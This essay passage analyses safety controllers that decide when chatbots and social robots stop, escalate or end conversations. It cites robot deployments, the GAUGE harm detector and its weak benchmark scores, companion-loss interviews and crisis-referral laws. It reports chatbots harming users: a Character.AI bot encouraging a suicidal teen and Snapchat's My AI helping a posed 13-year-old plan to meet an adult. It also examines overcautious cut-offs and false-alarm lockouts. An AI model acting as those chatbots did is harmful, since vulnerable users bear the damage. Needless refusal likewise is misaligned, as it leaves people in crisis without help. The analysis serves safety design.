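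The observer also assessed what users said, and some of the replies it flagged may have been signs of progress. It flagged 12% of their replies as too specific for small talk, and 85% of these came after the first three sessions. Each person had about nine sessions, so two thirds would have come then if the rate had stayed constant. The team thinks the rise reflects people becoming comfortable enough to talk about more personal things. Some mentioned bullying at work or the death of a relative. A controller that escalated whenever a user departed from the expected pattern would have restricted these users just as they began to confide.

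The system's most cautious decisions were about whether to start a conversation. If its camera detected two or more people and its microphone picked up a live conversation, the robot skipped the planned session. It then gradually scheduled sessions more often to make up for missed ones. Ramnauth and colleagues write that inaction was often the most important safety behaviour in the home. Skipping a session usually takes less from the user than other restrictions, because the user has not yet begun to rely on the conversation.

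### De-escalation with an adult nearby

The third deployment used a robot called RESET in a public school for kindergarten to fifth grade. Many schools have a quiet room where staff take overwhelmed children. For a month, the robot offered children in such a room short activities such as breathing exercises, drawing, storytelling and small talk. The designers wanted to help them return to class sooner, so they did not want the robot to hold their attention for long.

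RESET had two levels of control. Each activity had its own observer that checked the robot's words and timing. A higher-level observer decided whether to start an activity, stay silent, stop or switch activities. It might switch from conversation to a breathing activity if the child was fixated on one subject, or stop prompting after repeated refusals. When the child's state was unclear, it used cautious defaults.

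That makes the design roughly fail-closed, but it wasn't one-way, because the robot could return to conversation when the child calmed down. It also shows why a system needs more than one way to scale back its responses. An upset child may need fewer questions and slower speech, so a controller that sent a long message full of advice might make things worse, even if every sentence was safe.

Ramnauth and colleagues give no figures on how quickly the children recovered, and they present the three deployments as demonstrations that the approach can work, not as proof that it beats alternatives. Stopping is also easier in their setting than in a chat. When the robot ended an activity, the child was still in a school with staff whose job was to help, whereas an adult who loses a chat at home at night may have nobody to turn to.

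### Can a detector tell that a conversation is making someone worse?

Any rule that treats people in distress differently needs a way to recognise them. Park, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, studied the related problem of detecting replies that worsen a user's emotional state without containing any offensive words. For example, a chatbot might agree warmly with everything a hopeless person says.

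Their detector, GAUGE, looks inside the model as it writes. Before each word, a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. GAUGE records the probabilities of words from a list of emotional terms and averages them over the reply to get a vector $\mathbf{z}$. From labelled examples, it has already learned a direction $\lambda$ that is typical of harmful replies. One of its two scores measures how closely the two point the same way:

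$$\text{score}=\cos(\lambda,\mathbf{z})$$

GAUGE needs no second model and slowed the chatbot by only 2% to 3% in the team's measurements. Park and colleagues compared it with other detectors on DiaSafety, a collection of labelled exchanges. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful exchange above a random safe one, so 0.5 means chance performance. F1 combines the share of harmful exchanges a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

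| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GAUGE, best version | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| HateBERT, trained on abusive language | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Model told to refuse harmful conversations | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| ToxicBERT, trained on toxic language | 0.34 | 0.26 |

GAUGE came first, but even its result is too weak for a latch. The scores of the detectors that performed at chance suggest that about 46% of the test exchanges were harmful. If so, a detector that flagged every single exchange would have an F1 of

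$$\frac{2\times 0.46}{1+0.46}\approx 0.63$$

which is almost as high as GAUGE's.

ToxicBERT's AUROC of 0.34 means that it usually rated the safe exchange as more toxic than the harmful one. Reversing its verdicts would give 0.66, practically the same as GAUGE. Harmful replies in this test apparently tended to sound nicer than safe ones, so a controller that monitors hostility, as Gubernaut does, would be measuring the wrong thing to detect this kind of harm.

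The model that was told to refuse harmful conversations, Llama 3.1 8B, performed at chance. This result is a reason for caution about designs that let the chatbot decide whether to end a conversation, as Claude's ending feature does. But the model is small, and its instruction covered conversations that were clearly harmful, violent or abusive, which most of the test conversations were not.

GAUGE may also flag good replies. Park and colleagues mention that a sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score as risky because it contains words for negative feelings. With a latch, one sympathetic sentence might restrict the chatbot for the rest of the conversation.

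Each exchange in DiaSafety is a single turn, so the test doesn't measure how well any of these detectors would work during a real crisis lasting an hour. Because GAUGE evaluates the chatbot's reply rather than the user's condition, an alarm from such a detector is a good reason to replace the reply but gives little support for ending the conversation.

### What people report losing

For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people aged 21 to 34 who had a chatbot as a friend or, more often, a romantic partner. The participants had used their chatbots for six months on average. One of the three kinds of uncertainty they described came from the company behind the chatbot, which can change or withdraw it at any time.

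Seventeen of the 25 used ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant. So even a company that doesn't sell its product as a companion can't assume that nobody will miss a particular model. If the system switched models at a sensitive moment, these users could feel as if someone else had taken over the conversation.

The participants coped by looking for information, avoiding certain topics, lowering their expectations or withdrawing from the relationship. If users learn that mentioning suicidal thoughts changes or ends the conversation, some may avoid mentioning them, and the detector will lose its most important signal. Zhang and Xie's study wasn't designed to test for this effect, but it would be a serious drawback of strict controls, and it would be hard to notice because the number of alarms would fall.

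Zhang and Xie's review of earlier research includes two cases of sudden loss. In 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, then restored it after a public outcry. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, users described grief comparable to that of losing a loved one.

These accounts are evidence of distress, but they don't measure lasting harm or show how common the distress was. Zhang and Xie recruited only people who already had close relationships with chatbots, mostly through a Chinese social media platform, so their sample can't show how a typical user would react. The two cases also differ from a false termination because Soulmate's users lost their companion for good, whereas someone whose chat ends can usually open another within seconds. But a false termination could cut someone off during an emergency, which neither case necessarily involved. Evidence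 of grief over a lost companion therefore can't establish how dangerous it is to interrupt someone in a crisis.

To measure the second, a study would have to find out what people in crisis did after a chat ended and compare them with similar people whose chats continued. None of the studies described here did that. A company couldn't ethically cut off people in danger at random, but it could compare different ways of closing a conversation after the user had reached a human helper. It could also ask users a few days later whether a safety message had led them to contact anyone.

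### The case for ending and the case against

People who want chatbots to be able to end harmful conversations have more than one kind of conversation in mind. In the kind Anthropic describes, the user keeps demanding harmful material or abusing the model after repeated refusals. Continuing has little value because the user wants only what the model won't provide, and each new message is another chance to get it. The model's welfare, if it matters, is a further reason to end the conversation.

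In other cases, the chatbot itself is doing the harm, and the conversation should not continue as it is. Park and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and whose death led to a lawsuit in 2024. By their account, the chatbot stayed in its romantic role and responded with encouragement when he made veiled references to ending his life. They also describe a test in which a researcher posed as a 13-year-old girl planning a secret trip to meet a 31-year-old man, and Snapchat's My AI helped with the plan.

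The argument against ending these conversations is that a person in danger may have told nobody except the chatbot. Ending the conversation then removes the only contact they have, and the rejection itself may hurt. The system also can no longer offer help or detect whether the danger has passed. Anthropic follows this reasoning for one group by not letting its models end conversations with users at imminent risk. This reflects a judgment that ending the conversation would be more dangerous than continuing it, and the company's announcement doesn't cite a study that measured this.

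Much of the disagreement goes away once stopping the chatbot and cutting off the user are separate decisions. In the Character.AI case, the harmful part was the role-play. A controller could have ended it immediately and permanently and kept the conversation open with plain messages and a route to a human. This is one-way escalation with stabilise as the highest rung. The argument for cutting off the user is strongest with abusers and attackers, who lose little that they are entitled to.

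A person in crisis may also be abusive, swearing at the chatbot and repeatedly asking it for dangerous information. Under Anthropic's instructions, the risk to the person takes priority and the chat stays open. A controller that gave insults priority over signs of crisis would cut off people who express distress as anger.

Even a conversation that stays open can fail the user. Ramnauth and colleagues imagine someone who tells a support chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. A kind reply that suggests resting and revisiting things tomorrow would pass most checks on tone and content. But if the person had already decided to end their life, that reply would have missed the chance to find out. Ramnauth and colleagues propose that the observer simulate how the user might respond to a draft and reject drafts that often lead to an emergency. Like ReGuard, this approach would act while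 recovery is still possible, but they have not built it, and a simulated user may not respond as a desperate person would.

### What the law requires at that moment

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, allows a companion chatbot to engage with users only if its operator maintains a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The rule is fail-closed for the company because a chatbot without a protocol may not operate.

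Within the conversation, however, the law requires a referral but doesn't specify whether the chat must then end or continue. A controller that closed the session without a referral would conflict with the protocol. One that sent a hotline number would apparently comply whether it then closed the session immediately or let the chat continue.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A regulator can't tell from that number alone whether a detector works, because a company whose detector reacts to every mention of medication would report more referrals than one whose detector finds only people in danger. To judge the controllers, the regulator would also need to know how many referrals were mistaken, how many users in danger received none, and how often the conversation ended right after a referral.

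China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The country's internet regulator had published a draft in December 2025 that went further than California's law. It required a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, and required the provider to try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. Providers also had to make it easy for users to leave and give notice before withdrawing a service or feature. The final rules may differ from the draft, so the draft is a better guide to the regulator's thinking than to companies' present duties.

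To avoid abandoning the user, the draft proposes that somebody else must be there before the chatbot withdraws. This is closer to a school quiet room than to a hotline number on a screen. However, it requires enough trained people at all hours, and each false alarm would bring a stranger into a private conversation. Contacting a relative could be dangerous if that relative caused the user's distress.

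### Keeping the latch when the user comes back

When Bing Chat or Claude ended a conversation, the usual way to continue was to open a new chat. To stop a determined user from undoing a restriction this way, a company would have to apply the restriction to the user's account.

False alarms would then accumulate over months instead of turns. Suppose that only 0.1% of safe sessions set the latch by mistake, and that a user opens 200 chats a year. With independent errors, the chance of being locked out at least once during the year is

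$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 18\%$$

At 1% per session, the figure would be 87%. Clustering would lower these figures for the whole population, but the nurse who asks about overdoses for her work would be locked out almost immediately.

A person would have to do the reset. If a million users each had 200 chats a year, about 180,000 of them would need at least one review a year at the lower rate. At ten minutes per review, that would be 30,000 hours of work, or about 17 full-time reviewers. A large company could probably afford this, but the delay and the intrusion on users' privacy would be greater obstacles.

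A lasting latch would also require the company to keep a record such as "this person may be suicidal" or "this person may be planning violence" and link it to an identity. The record could leak, or a court could demand it. People who share an account would inherit one another's restrictions. Even without such records, 12 of the 50 adults with autism in the small-talk team's survey were wary of having the robot at home, and one worried about others overhearing. The team responded with a portable system that let participants choose where and when the robot would talk to them.

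An attacker could evade the latch by opening a second account. The latch would mainly hurt people who couldn't replace what they had lost, such as someone with months of conversations with a companion chatbot. A company could prevent second accounts by verifying every user's identity, but then everyone would lose anonymity, including people who talk to a chatbot because they don't want anyone to know.

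An account could carry a restriction milder than a ban into the next chat. The chat would open normally, but the role-play that caused the trouble would stay off and a link to human help would stay visible. After a false alarm, the user would lose one feature until somebody reviewed the restriction. It would still be one-way, since neither the chatbot nor a new session could lift it. The company would need to store a record, but "role-play off" reveals less about a person than the reason for it, and the company could delete the conversation behind it after the review.
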